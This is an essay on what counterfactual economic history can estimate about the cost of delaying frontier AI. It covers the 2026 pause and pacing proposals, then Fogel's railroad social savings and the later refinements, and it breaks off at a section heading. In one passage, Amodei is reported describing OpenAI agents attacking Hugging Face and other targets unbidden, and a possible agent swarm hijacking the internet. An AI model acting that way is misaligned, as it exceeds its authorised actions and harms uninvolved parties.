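# The cost of delaying frontier AI: what counterfactual economic history can and cannot estimate

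## What a slowdown of frontier AI would change, and what its cost includes

Frontier AI means the most capable AI models at a given time. A pause stops those models from improving for a while, and a slowdown makes them improve more slowly. Either one has a cost, because people get the benefits of better models later. Nobody can observe that cost directly, but economic historians have estimated something related: what a country would have lost if it had never had railroads, steam engines or electric power. In 2026, several people with influence over AI proposed ways to slow it down, which made it a practical question whether the historians' methods can put a credible lower or upper bound on the cost of delay.

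### The proposals of 2026

On July 28, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies, including the chief executive of Anthropic and the chief scientist of OpenAI, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, according to the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. They did not ask any company to slow down now, as Nolan (2026) noted in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The signers want the option of slowing later, and they want governments involved because a company that slows alone falls behind its rivals, even though everyone may be safer if all slow together. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* calls this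 a prisoner's dilemma.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in two essays. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models, and he proposed three steps. First, outside evaluators would get employee-like access to each company. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, the governments of those countries would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". It would allow more time for safeguards and for alignment, the work of making a model behave as people intend.

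In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlined possible legislation. One element is a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve its successors. The aim is to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build better AI models. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) reported that Anthropic would voluntarily try a 14-day version. The wait restricts research on the capabilities of future models but not customers' use of the new model. Anthropic had also delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest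 AI model over safety concerns* (2026). This delay postpones one future model without withdrawing any existing ones. Amodei's legislation could be more restrictive, since it would block the training or deployment of models whose capabilities had outpaced their safety measures.

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, thought this was a step in the right direction but too small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, called for a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, and then an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown with China. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland wanted development to resume as slowly as the United States could go without losing. The pause targets work on better models, not the everyday use of finished ones.

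The most sweeping proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September and that has not become law. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would permanently ban such systems. It would also pause the development of "advanced" AI, meaning systems trained with 10^25 or more computing operations, according to Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026). The pause would begin at once and last until a new federal department had its staff and rules, so it has no fixed length. Work on smaller systems could continue, and Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause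 all AI, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

Whether today's best models would stay in use under the bill is less clear. It forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of six "precursor" traits, one of which is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Del Schlangen, in Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), pointed out that the sponsors credit current models with the ability to automate research in their own press release. If a court agreed that current models have this trait, the law would take away models that people already rely on, which is a different kind of loss from waiting longer for the next one. In a small precedent, Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks earlier in 2026 to comply with export controls,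 as Nolan reported.

### How late would anything arrive?

A six-week measure may delay later developments by less than six weeks. Lifland used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to project that Anthropic's postponement would delay the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which he thought was a slight underestimate. Research continued during the postponement, so the training run that starts in January can presumably use the findings. This is an example of catch-up, in which faster progress after a delay closes some or all of the gap.

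A waiting period works differently because it applies again to each new model. Lifland projected that a 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout the coming acceleration, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. For a 60-to-90-day wait, he projected delays of about two months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively, on the generous assumption that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. These are medians of wide distributions, and nobody can yet check the model against what happens. The exact figures therefore deserve little weight, but the difference between six weeks and three days is large enough to remain even if the estimates are considerably off.

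Amodei calls the same six weeks "very substantial", but he and Lifland are measuring different things. Amodei says US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so in a six-week delay Anthropic could lose a good part of any lead it has. Its customers would lose much less, because they could switch to OpenAI or Google in the meantime. An estimate of a delay's cost to society has to start with the customers and what they would do instead.

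### The world without the new model

A counterfactual is a specified account of what would have happened had one thing been different, such as the American economy of 1890 with everything but the railroads. The comparator is the next-best alternative people would have used instead, such as canal boats. A technology is worth only what it adds over its comparator, so if canal boats do the job nearly as well, railroads are worth little, however much freight they carry.

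The cost of a worldwide pause in frontier AI depends on how the delayed AI compares with what people would have during the pause, which would be better than today's AI. In the forum post *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, Charlie_Guthmann (2026) listed what could still improve while frontier training stood still. Teams could fine-tune existing models, which means training them further, using perhaps a hundredth of the original computing power each year. They could also improve the software that connects models to tools and files. Companies could reorganise their work around the models, and data centres could run them more efficiently. Charlie_Guthmann asked how much such a pause would reduce the growth of GDP and AI capabilities over one year or five, and had seen no great analysis of the question.

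Diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms and households after it becomes available, would continue too. It usually takes years. A law firm that has not yet adopted the models of 2026 can adopt them in 2028, even during a pause. So the first year of a pause probably costs less than the third, because the gap between the best model people have and the best model they would have had starts at zero and widens for as long as the pause lasts.

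The answer also depends on who pauses. If one company stops, the model it delays should be compared with its rivals' newest model. If all American companies stop, the comparison is with the best foreign model. ABC News reported that Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than six to twelve months. Users are limited to existing models only if every company stops.

The effect of a pause also depends on when it happens. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If that is right, a one-month pause in late 2026 would forgo about as much progress on such tasks as a two-month pause would have in late 2025. An estimate of the cost per month of delay therefore means little unless it specifies which month, who is delayed, and what work continues in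 the meantime.

### What counts as a loss

Welfare, in economics, means how well off people are, counting everything they value: health, safety and free time as well as goods. GDP is the market value of what an economy produces in a year. The two often rise and fall together, but a free chatbot that correctly tells a parent that a child's rash is harmless raises welfare and adds next to nothing to GDP. Rebuilding a house after a fire adds to GDP but leaves the owner no better off than before the fire. An estimate of the GDP lost to a pause is therefore only a partial estimate of the welfare lost, and could be too high or too low.

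Much of what GDP leaves out is consumer surplus, the amount that buyers would have paid for a good beyond what they did pay. Someone who would pay $60 a month for an AI subscription and gets it for $20 has a surplus of $40. To estimate how much surplus a delay destroys, economists need the elasticity of demand, the percentage change in the quantity people buy when the price changes by one percent. If a 10% price cut leads people to buy 20% more, the elasticity is 2 (strictly −2, but economists often drop the sign). Elasticity matters because people can buy less when the price is higher. If a legal search costs ten times as much without a new model, clients who need every search will pay the higher price and lose the full difference. Clients who would have ordered searches mainly because they were cheap will order fewer, and will lose less than the price difference on each search they give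 up. An estimate that assumes everyone would keep buying the same quantity at the higher price will overstate the loss, sometimes by a great deal.

The corresponding measure on the production side is total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of all inputs combined. A bakery that makes 5% more bread with the same staff, ovens and flour has raised its TFP by 5%. Economists often look for a technology's effect on a whole economy in TFP growth, because that is the part of growth that more labour and machinery cannot explain.

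A delay makes benefits arrive later, so its cost also depends on discounting, the practice of giving a benefit less weight the later it comes. At a rate of 3% a year, $100 that arrives in ten years counts as about $74 today. With discounting, a delay has some cost even if every benefit eventually arrives in full. Discounting also reduces the weight of a delay's effects on the far future, good or bad, so the choice of rate can determine the result before anyone considers evidence about AI.

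The losses from delay are hardest to price for a general-purpose technology, one that many industries use, that keeps improving, and that leads to further inventions. The electric motor, for example, first drove factory machinery and later made the household refrigerator possible. Frontier AI's use in software, medicine and scientific research suggests that it belongs in this class. If it does, a delay also postpones inventions that nobody has thought of yet, and there is no demand curve from which to estimate their value.

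### Worth, lateness and whether to wait

People who argue about slowing AI often confuse the technology's total value, the loss from delaying it, and the net effect once the benefits of delay are counted. Suppose a town plans a bridge that will open in 2030, stand until 2080, and save residents $1 million a year in time and fuel. Without discounting, the bridge is worth $50 million. If it opens a year late and still comes down in 2080, the delay costs $1 million, a fiftieth of the bridge's value. But if the builders spend the extra year on repairs that remove a 5% chance of a collapse that would do $100 million of damage, the delay avoids $5 million in expected harm, and the town comes out $4 million ahead.

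The $1 million is the gross cost of delay, the benefit lost by waiting. The net cost subtracts the harm that waiting avoids, and here it is negative. A claim that AI will be worth trillions of dollars corresponds to the $50 million. Estimating the cost of a year's delay also requires working out how much of that value the delay would remove. The claim doesn't establish whether the delay would be a mistake.

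Amodei's September essay describes both benefits that a slowdown could delay and harms that it might prevent. He believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he mentions that his own father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. Even if progress later caught up, it would not help patients who had died during the delay. Amodei also describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked the company Hugging Face and other targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers, possibly causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

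Waiting avoids that damage only if somebody uses the time to make it less likely. Amodei thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because the models of the day were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He now thinks that an extra year or two, well spent, could greatly reduce the risk, while Lifland thinks that getting the risk very low would take many years. Two people who agree on the gross cost of each year of delay could still disagree about whether to pause, because they differ on how many years it would take to reduce the risk by a given amount.

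The net figure also has to include any harm the delay causes. Amodei's first objection to a pause is that authoritarian states might build powerful AI before democracies do. Lifland's answer is to seek an international agreement and resume development if none is possible. Formal models of catastrophic risk are attempts to put all of these terms on one scale, and their results depend heavily on probabilities nobody has been able to measure.

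### Why economic history comes into it

The gross cost looks easier to estimate because it concerns the ordinary benefits of a useful technology, which are documented for past technologies. Railroads, steam engines and electric power spread through whole economies over decades, and historians can see the outcome. Robert Fogel could estimate what the United States would have paid to move its 1890 freight by water and wagon because the tonnages and rates were on record. Most of the equivalent records for AI do not exist.

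The available figures for frontier AI reflect expectations. Axios estimated that roughly 40% of the stock market, along with a record one-third of American wealth, depends on expectations about AI. Stock prices reflect the profits investors hope for but leave out the surplus that goes to users, and they can change with investors' mood as easily as with the technology. The historical estimates are also limited, because most of them measure what a country would have lost by never having a technology, while a pause would only delay it. But they are based on things that happened, and when two historians disagree about the value of a railroad, a reader can usually find the assumption that divides them.

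## The cost-saving method and American railroads

A social saving is the extra cost of doing everything a technology did in a given year with the comparator instead. To calculate one, take the old price, subtract the new price, and multiply the difference by the quantity people buy at the new price:

social saving = (old price − new price) × new quantity

Henry Ford's production line cut the price of a Model T by $786 between 1909 and 1916, in 1916 dollars, and he sold 577,036 of the cars in 1916. The social saving for that year was therefore about $453 million, or 1% of American GDP, according to Leunig's *Social savings* (2010), a survey of the method. This saving is easy to estimate because the car's old price is on record and would probably have changed little by 1916 without the production line. Railroads are harder because historians have to work out what boats and wagons would have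 charged in 1890 in a country without trains.

Robert Fogel developed the measure around 1960 to test a belief that few American historians then questioned, that the country could not have grown as it did without railroads. In 1851–52 boats carried six times as much freight as railroads, and by 1889 railroads carried five times as much as boats. Fogel (1962) argued in *A Quantitative Approach to the Study of Railroads in American Economic Growth* that a small difference in cost could have caused this whole shift, which had seemed to prove the belief. He imagined a Chicago merchant who earns nine cents on each 90-cent bushel of wheat. If rail saves him two cents a bushel, his profit rises by 22%, so he and his competitors switch from boats to rail. Yet the saving on all the wheat that switched would be just $3.3 million a year, when gross national product (GNP), a measure similar to GDP, was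 about $12 billion.

### Shipping grain and meat to the East

Fogel began with what he called interregional trade. In 1890 about 15.7 million tons of wheat, corn, beef and pork travelled from the major Midwestern markets, such as Chicago and St. Louis, to some ninety cities in the East and South. He asked what it would have cost to move the same goods between the same cities without trains.

Moving a ton one mile cost about 25 cents by wagon and less than one cent by rail. Grain alone came to 12.7 million tons and travelled some 900 miles on average, so moving it by wagon would have added about $2.86 billion to shipping costs. Fogel guessed that livestock and road upkeep would raise this to $4 billion, more than a third of GNP. He thought a loss of that size would have set the economy back two decades.

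But nobody would have sent wheat from Chicago to New York by wagon. All the Midwestern markets stood on navigable water, and so did most of the cities that bought from them. Water rates were also lower than rail rates. Shipping wheat from Chicago to New York cost 0.523 cents per ton-mile by rail and 0.186 cents by lake and canal. Water routes were longer, averaging 1,574 miles against 926 by rail in a sample of thirty routes, but shipping by water would still have cost $38 million less than was actually spent.

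Merchants nevertheless preferred trains, so shipping by water must have had costs that its rates did not include. Fogel identified six and estimated each in dollars. The table combines the two that concern delay.

| Cost of doing without railroads in interregional farm trade, 1890 | $ million |
|---|---|
| Water freight charges minus actual freight charges | −38 |
| Cargo losses | 6 |
| Moving cargo from one vessel to another | 16 |
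| Larger stocks, because boats were slow and the routes closed for five months a year | 48 |
| Wagon haulage to cities away from the water | 20 |
| Canal and river works that taxpayers had funded | 18 |
| Total | 70 |

The most inventive item was the cost of larger stocks. Nobody had estimated the cost of slow boats and frozen canals, though these had always seemed to rule out water as a serious substitute for railroads. Fogel reasoned that Eastern cities could have coped by storing more food. If boats took a month longer than trains, the cities would have needed an extra twelfth of a year's shipments, plus five-twelfths to cover the five months without navigation. The total, half a year's shipments, was worth about $297 million. Tying up that much money would have cost $18 million a year at 6% interest, and storage another $30 million.

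The total of $70 million is about 0.6% of GNP, which Fogel rounded to "about 1 per cent". Even if the railroads had carried everything free, the saving would have risen only to 1.3%. The saving is nearly sixty times larger when the same rail shipments are compared with wagons instead of boats.

Fogel planned to find the cheapest set of water routes by linear programming, a mathematical technique for minimizing cost while meeting a set of requirements. He never solved the problem, as the economic historian Lance Davis noted in a review of Fogel's 1964 book, *Railroads and American Economic Growth*. Fogel instead used the routes he assumed the solution would contain. If his guesses were poor, water transport would have been cheaper than he thought and the true saving from railroads smaller.

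### Five thousand miles of imaginary canals

Intraregional trade moved grain from the farm to the nearest large market, such as Chicago, from which it could be shipped to New York. The alternative to rail for this trade was often a wagon for at least part of the way. In his 1964 book, Fogel estimated the saving by two methods, which he named alpha and beta.

Alpha, the literal version of the definition, is the extra cost of using water and wagons to move everything the railroads moved. This gives absurd results for a farm far from any river, because the wagon bill could be several times the value of the crop. The farmer would stop farming there, so the railroad can't be worth more to that land in a year than the value of what grows on it. Beta is therefore calculated as if farmers had abandoned such land, and it includes the lost land value.

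According to Davis, alpha came to 2.8% of GNP after Fogel added indirect costs like those in the table. Fogel calculated alpha from a sample of counties in the North Atlantic region, which he admitted might not represent the country. Beta came to 2.1%. Neither figure allowed for new canals or better roads.

But Americans without railroads would surely have dug more canals. About three-quarters of the lost land value was in Illinois, Iowa, Nebraska and Kansas, and Fogel studied terrain maps to see where canals could have gone. He designed 37 canals totaling 5,000 miles and documented their routes and gradients. Including these canals and improved roads lowered alpha to 1.2% of GNP and beta to 1.0%.

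So more than half of the intraregional saving disappears when the counterfactual allows new construction. The exact cost of the hypothetical canals has little effect on the estimate. In *Notes on the Social Saving Controversy* (1979), Fogel put their annual cost, including interest and depreciation, at $11.3 million. If construction had cost twice as much as he estimated, the total saving on farm products would have risen only from 1.8% to 1.9% of GNP. The economist Paul David pointed out that the canals would have returned more than 50% a year on the investment, which makes it more plausible that somebody would have built them. It may also mean that Fogel stopped adding canals well before further ones would have become unprofitable.

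Fogel's totals differ in the traffic they cover and the alternatives to railroads they are based on. His estimate of the saving on farm products is 2.7% of GNP with only the waterways and roads that existed (0.6% for interregional trade plus the beta figure of 2.1%). It falls to 1.8% when he uses alpha and allows for the new canals and better roads. His best-known total, 4.7%, covers all freight, including manufactured goods and minerals, but not passengers. Leunig calls the extension of the estimate from farm products to other goods rather crude.

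These percentages can also be converted roughly into time. Fogel estimated that losing 1% of national income would have set the economy back by about three months. Davis gives three months as the effect of never having had railroads at all, but Fogel's original calculation covered only the interregional farm trade. At the same rate, losing 4.7% would have set the economy back by about 14 months.

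Albert Fishlow's 1965 study of American railroads produced larger numbers than Fogel's. He put the saving on freight at 3.7% of GNP as early as 1859, and his figure for 1890 is about double Fogel's, a difference of some $0.6 billion. Crafts (2004), in *Social Savings as a Measure of The Contribution of a New Technology*, reports that Fishlow was still arguing in 2000 for at least 10% of GDP. The two men agreed about the method, and Leunig attributes the gap mainly to how they treated the data, especially in estimating the cost of the alternative. Neither figure should be treated as exact, since two careful historians differed by a factor of two about the same country in the same year.

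Fishlow and Fogel did agree that the most valuable railroads were often quiet ones, in places with no other cheap transport. Fishlow attributed only 8% of the total saving to the trunk lines, the busy main routes that mostly ran where boats already offered good service. In Fogel's alpha estimate, 85% of the saving came from replacing wagons.

### Why Fogel called it an upper bound

Fogel intended his figures to be too high. His calculation assumes that a country without railroads would have sent the same goods between the same places, although people would have made other arrangements. They could have grown more food in the East and South, or moved some workers out of farming. Different cities would have grown. Each of these changes would have reduced the loss, but Fogel had no good way to estimate by how much.

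He also chose assumptions that worked against his own conclusion. He counted the cost of a month's delay against water transport, although the evidence suggested that boats were less than a week slower. He also counted the cost of five months of extra stocks, although a harvest has to be stored somewhere until people eat it. He picked 1890 because the railroads' advantage was greatest then. He argued that if the saving was small that year, it must have been small throughout the previous half-century.

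Overstating the saving made sense because Fogel wanted to show that railroads were not indispensable. If even an exaggerated saving is small, the true one must be small as well. The method is less useful for estimating how much railroads were worth, because the true value could be anywhere below the upper bound. Similarly, a reliable upper bound on the cost of delaying frontier AI could show that the cost was small, but not that it was large.

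### From social saving to consumer surplus

Much of the exaggeration comes from using the quantity sold at the new price, which assumes that the elasticity of demand is zero. Few of Ford's 577,036 customers would have bought a Model T for $1,146, its old price in 1916 dollars. Their actual gain is the consumer surplus that the price cut created.

Suppose a train fare falls from $2 to $1 and the number of journeys rises from 50 to 100. Spending stays at $100, as it does whenever the elasticity of demand is 1. The social saving is $1 on each of 100 journeys, or $100. Travellers save $50 on the 50 journeys they would have made anyway. They make the other 50 at $1 but would not have made them at $2, so they gain between nothing and $1 on each. Adding up those gains along the demand curve gives about $19. Consumer surplus therefore rises by about $69, or 69% of the social saving.

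With a larger price cut, the gap widens. If the fare falls from $10 to $1 and journeys rise from 10 to 100, the social saving is $900 but consumers gain only about $230, or 26%. For an elasticity of 1, the general formula is

consumer surplus ÷ social saving = ln(φ) ÷ (φ − 1)

where φ is the old price divided by the new one and ln is the natural logarithm. For any other elasticity η, the ratio is (φ^(1−η) − 1) ÷ ((1 − η)(φ − 1)). Raising either the elasticity or the price ratio makes the social saving more misleading. A price cut of 10% at an elasticity of 1 gives a ratio of 95%, so for modest improvements the correction hardly matters. For passenger trains in England and Wales in 1865, James Foreman-Peck estimated a price ratio of at least 8 and an elasticity of 1.3. At those values the social saving is 4.5 times the consumer surplus. His alternative values, 12 and 1.5, make it 7.7 times.

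J. Hayden Boyd and Gary Walton pressed this point in 1972. They found good evidence that the elasticity of demand for American rail travel was about 1, which reduced their estimate of the passenger saving by 45%. Fogel agreed that historians should estimate elasticities instead of assuming they are zero. He calculated that an elasticity of 1 would lower his own estimate of the saving on farm products by 28% and Fishlow's estimate of the saving on freight by 48%. By the formula, those corrections imply that the alternative cost roughly 1.9 times as much as rail in Fogel's estimate and 3.3 times as much in Fishlow's. The correction narrows the gap between the two estimates because it is larger when the alternative is more expensive.

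Crafts thinks the elasticity for freight was probably nearer 0.5, and suggests as a rule of thumb that the published savings are about twice the true ones. At that elasticity, the formula gives this result only if the alternative cost about nine times as much as rail, which is plausible for wagons. If the alternative cost twice as much as rail, the true savings are just 17% lower than the published ones. Myszczyszyn calculated social savings for Germany in 1895 of 2.82% and 5.04% of GDP, using two versions of the equation. With an elasticity of 1.38, these fell to 1.27% and 2.18%.

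### Were the prices right?

Peter McClelland objected in 1968 that Fogel had measured prices, whereas society gains only when costs fall. If a railroad cuts its rates by giving up monopoly profits, shippers gain what its owners lose and the country as a whole saves nothing. The problem is also practical, because historians can often find old prices but rarely old costs. Fogel replied by estimating how far railroad rates might have exceeded marginal cost, the cost of carrying one more ton. Allowing for this difference, and for the extra traffic that lower rates would have attracted, raised his estimate of the saving on farm products from 1.78% to 1.93% of GNP.

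The objection also applies to boats, but New York's canals were hardly a monopoly. At the start of 1883 they had 4,749 registered boats and almost as many owners, and a state report blamed the owners' troubles on their failure to combine. Stanley Lebergott went to the opposite extreme and argued from competition that the saving was zero, because boats and trains could both survive only if they cost shippers the same. That follows only if shippers saw no difference between a boat and a train, and many did see a difference.

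McClelland also doubted that canals could have taken on the railroads' traffic at 1890 rates, because more boats might have meant queues at the locks. The Erie Canal, the most likely bottleneck, carried 3.2 million tons in 1890 and could have carried about 10 million. Fogel calculated that the diverted farm trade could have brought the total to 13 million at most, which was too much for the Erie but well within the capacity of the New York State Barge Canal, a later, larger waterway whose costs he was willing to use instead. Fishlow added that canal traffic doubled between 1859 and 1863 while rates, apart from a temporary rise, barely changed. Some critics thought that many of Fogel's rivers were too shallow for heavy traffic. He answered that building canals alongside 5,000 miles of them would have added only 0.1% of GNP to the saving.

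Heavy traffic might equally have made water transport cheaper by paying for wider canals and bigger boats. Investors had little reason to improve canals that had lost their customers to railroads, so the canals of 1890 may be a poor guide to what canals could have become. This possibility is another reason to treat Fogel's estimate as an upper bound.

Thomas Holmes and James Schmitz, economists at the Minneapolis Fed, think the bias is in the opposite direction. The bank's *Railroad Redux* (2001) explains their argument that railroads helped keep water rates low in 1890. Dockworkers at transfer points such as New Orleans could hold up a whole trade route, and they earned two to three times as much as other freight handlers. When railroads gave shippers another route, the dockworkers had to make concessions. Between 1885 and 1905, some New Orleans unions changed their rules to speed up work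 by 20%. Without railroads, shippers would have faced higher water rates than the ones Fogel used.

This is a serious challenge, because the calculation needs the alternative's price in a world without the technology, and historians can see only its price in a world with it. Holmes and Schmitz expected a full calculation to give a number "much larger" than 5%, but they did not provide one. Fogel's figures allow a rough check for the interregional trade. They imply an actual freight bill of about $88 million and a water freight bill of about $50 million, so doubling every water rate would add $50 million to the saving, raising it from 0.6% to 1% of GNP. Higher water rates would have mattered more for the rest of the country's freight, but to reach a number much larger than 5%, they would have to be very much higher or cause losses beyond the freight bill.

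### Gains outside the freight bill

Paul David's main criticism is that the social saving includes the benefit of cheaper transport but not of the cheaper manufacturing that can follow. When transport gets cheaper, a factory can sell to a larger market, and a larger factory may be able to make each item more cheaply. David suggested in 1969 that the full benefits could be ten times the social saving.

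He gave no example of an industry where this had happened, as Leunig points out, and Fogel looked for one. Fogel's best example was Bessemer steel, made in large plants that relied on railroads' demand for rails. Without that demand, smaller and more expensive open-hearth plants might have made all the country's steel. Fogel put the extra cost at no more than $7 million, or 0.06% of GNP. He also cited research on American manufacturing in the 1950s, which found that 10% more of every input gave roughly 10.4% to 11.3% more output. Scale economies of that size are much too small to multiply the value of railroads by ten.

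A tenfold correction is therefore hard to believe, but Fogel's steel example does not show that the right correction is close to zero. Leunig mentions the Sears mail-order company, whose 786-page catalogue offered perhaps 40,000 products in 1897. A business like that needed quick and reliable delivery all year, which canals could not provide. Cheap transport also makes it easier for firms to locate near one another, which can make them more productive. Crafts cites simulations in which effects of this kind add as much as 50% to the ordinary benefits of better transport. But he and Abay Mulatu found that the effect was small in Britain in 1911, because canals and coastal shipping had already made transport cheap.

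A 50% addition would raise Fogel's 4.7% to about 7%. His argument that railroads were not indispensable might still hold, but 4.7% would not be an upper bound for the whole economy. It is an upper bound on the direct gain to shippers, provided the water and wagon rates are right. Later historians used models of trade between regions to look for the gains his method leaves out.

### The price of a passenger's time

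Passengers care about travel time as well as fares. Canal boats and steamboats were cheaper than trains for American travellers in 1890, yet most people took the train. A calculation based on fares alone would imply that passenger trains made travellers worse off. Boyd and Walton therefore included the value of the time that trains saved, and put the American passenger saving at 2.6% of GNP, assuming an elasticity of 1. Readers cannot simply add this to Fogel's 4.7%, which assumes an elasticity of zero.

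Leunig (2006), in *Time is Money*, made a much more detailed study of England and Wales from 1843 to 1912. He calculated the full cost of each journey by adding the value of the passenger's time to the fare. He valued an hour of travel during working hours at what it cost the employer. For commuting and leisure travel, he used half the traveller's take-home wage, because modern studies find people value their own time at about that rate.

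Leunig then had to decide how each passenger would have travelled without trains. He assumed that first-class passengers would have hired a private carriage and second-class passengers would have sat inside a stagecoach. Gary Hawke, who had made the standard earlier estimate, assumed that third-class passengers would have ridden on the outside of the coach, but Leunig thought most would have walked. His evidence includes testimony from a Captain Lawes of the Manchester and Leeds Railroad, whose third-class passengers were mainly handloom weavers. Without the train, they would have had to walk into Manchester once a week, and taking it saved each of them at least half a day.

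By 1912 the passenger saving came to 14% of national income, 10% from time and 4% from fares. The share from time had grown mainly because more passengers would otherwise have had to walk. Consumer surplus was much lower, at 6%, because many people would not have made the trip on foot. That is still more than Fogel's figure for all American freight, and it comes from a benefit his calculation leaves out.

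Most of that gain, such as the weavers' free half-days, never appeared in national income. Boyd and Walton noted that their percentage measured how much GNP travellers would have given up to keep their trains, not how much GNP would have fallen without them. Hawke left leisure time out because most workers could not choose their hours and so could not turn the time they saved into wages. That would be a good reason to leave it out of GNP, but not to value it at zero in an estimate of welfare.

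Estimates of the saving from passenger travel also depend heavily on what rail travel is compared with. Hawke estimated the saving for 1865 at 1.6% of GDP if a first-class seat was as comfortable as the inside of a stagecoach, and 5.8% if it was as comfortable as a private carriage. Fishlow found that the saving halved when he used a lower price for the private carriage. Terry Gourvish concluded that the true figure could be anywhere from 0.6% to 14.2%.

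A more basic problem is that the formula treats a new technology as a cheaper way of getting the same thing, but no Briton in 1800 could have travelled overland at the speed of a train at any price. As Crafts notes, people can gain from a product with new qualities even if it costs as much as the old one, and a comparison of prices misses that gain. Leunig could include speed because he had timetables and wages from which to value the time saved. Where nobody can put a price on the new quality, a social saving may be too low, even though assuming that people would have bought the full quantity at the old price pushes the estimate up.

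### From China to Brazil

Historians have repeated Fogel's exercise for many other countries. The table shows some of the results that Crafts and Leunig collected. All of them assume an elasticity of zero.

| Country and year | Social saving of railways, % of national income |
|---|---|
| China, 1933 | 0.5 |
| United States, 1859 | 3.7 |
| England and Wales, 1865 | 4.1 |
| Russia, 1907 | 4.6 |
| United States, 1890 (Fogel) | 4.7 |
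| Colombia, 1924 | 4.8 |
| India, 1900 | 9.0 |
| England and Wales, 1890 | 10.2 |
| Argentina, 1913 | 26.0 |
| Mexico, 1910 | 31.5 |
| Brazil, 1913 | 18 to over 40 |

Water transport explains part of the pattern. Britain and the United States had canals and busy coastal shipping when the railways arrived, while Mexico and Brazil relied on much more expensive road transport. Fogel's estimate for a United States with only wagons, over a third of GNP, is close to the Latin American results. Russia, Colombia and China fit this explanation less well. Their savings may have been low because they had good rivers or flat land that kept wagon costs down, or because they built too few railways to save much. Leunig suggests also publishing the saving per mile of track, which would help to tell these explanations apart.

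The saving also depends heavily on the year. In England and Wales it rose from 4.1% to 10.2% in 25 years, as traffic grew and trains became more efficient. Comparing China in 1933 with Belgium in 1846, for which there is also an estimate, would confuse differences between the countries with differences between the dates.

Even for a single country and year, the estimated saving can depend more on the choice of comparator price than on anything else. The range for Brazil comes from one historian, William Summerhill, who made two estimates of what transport would have cost without railways. The saving was half as large with one as with the other. For Spain in 1912, an early study put the saving at 18.5%. Alfonso Herranz-Loncán later found a smaller gap between road and rail rates, and his estimates of the saving were 7% and 11%.

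At the time of Leunig's survey, no historian had estimated the railway saving for more than one country, so it was hard to tell whether estimates differed because of the author or the country. Some of the differences between countries are probably real. Bakker applied one method to cinema in three countries in 1938, comparing it with live entertainment. The saving was 2.3% of GDP in the United States, 1.37% in France and 0.32% in Britain. Live shows were much cheaper in Britain than in America, so British audiences saved less by going to the cinema. In France the difference was mostly one of taste, since the great majority of films were in English.

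## Railroads when the whole economy adjusts

Fogel took the freight of 1890 as given and asked what it would have cost to move it another way. But without railroads, many farms and factories would have been somewhere else or never existed, and people would have moved too. Economists can now account for these adjustments with models in which thousands of counties trade with one another. Estimates of the loss from having no railroads in 1890 differ widely between two studies that use such models. One estimate is about 3% of national income, close to Fogel's, and the other is about 27%.

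A railroad changes business even in places it never reaches, so simply comparing counties with and without a railroad does not show what the country would have been like without railroads. For example, a new line might let farmers in Iowa undersell farmers in a Vermont county that has no track.

### Market access

Donaldson and Hornbeck (2013), in *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, a paper that shares its title with Fogel's book, summed up these direct and indirect effects in one number for each county. They call it market access, a measure of how cheaply a place can trade with all other places, weighted by their size. In its simple form, the market access of place o is

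MA_o = Σ L_d ÷ (τ_od)^θ, summed over every other place d

Here L_d is the population of place d, and τ_od is the cost of a good delivered from o to d as a multiple of its price at o, so 1.5 means transport adds 50%. The exponent θ, the trade elasticity, determines how quickly trade shrinks as delivery gets more expensive.

Suppose that Hill, Mill and Port lie along one road, that a typical ton of goods is worth $40, and that θ is 3. Shipping a ton by wagon costs $20 from Hill to Mill and $40 from Mill to Port. Hill's goods reach Mill at 1.5 times their original price and Port at 2.5 times. Then a railroad opens between Mill and Port and charges $4 a ton. Hill's goods now reach Port at 1.6 times their original price, even though they still travel to Mill by wagon.

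| Town | Population | Market access before | Market access after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hill | 5,000 | 6,200 | 15,200 |
| Mill | 10,000 | 7,700 | 39,000 |
| Port | 50,000 | 1,600 | 8,700 |

Hill has no track, yet its market access rises to about two and a half times its old level. A historian who compared Mill, which has a railroad, with Hill, which doesn't, would miss everything Hill gained.

The full formula also gives a customer town less weight if it can easily buy from other suppliers. A railroad can therefore hurt a place by giving its customers easier access to competing suppliers. Donaldson and Hornbeck found the two versions of the formula so closely correlated across American counties that the choice hardly affected their estimates.

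### What farmland would have lost

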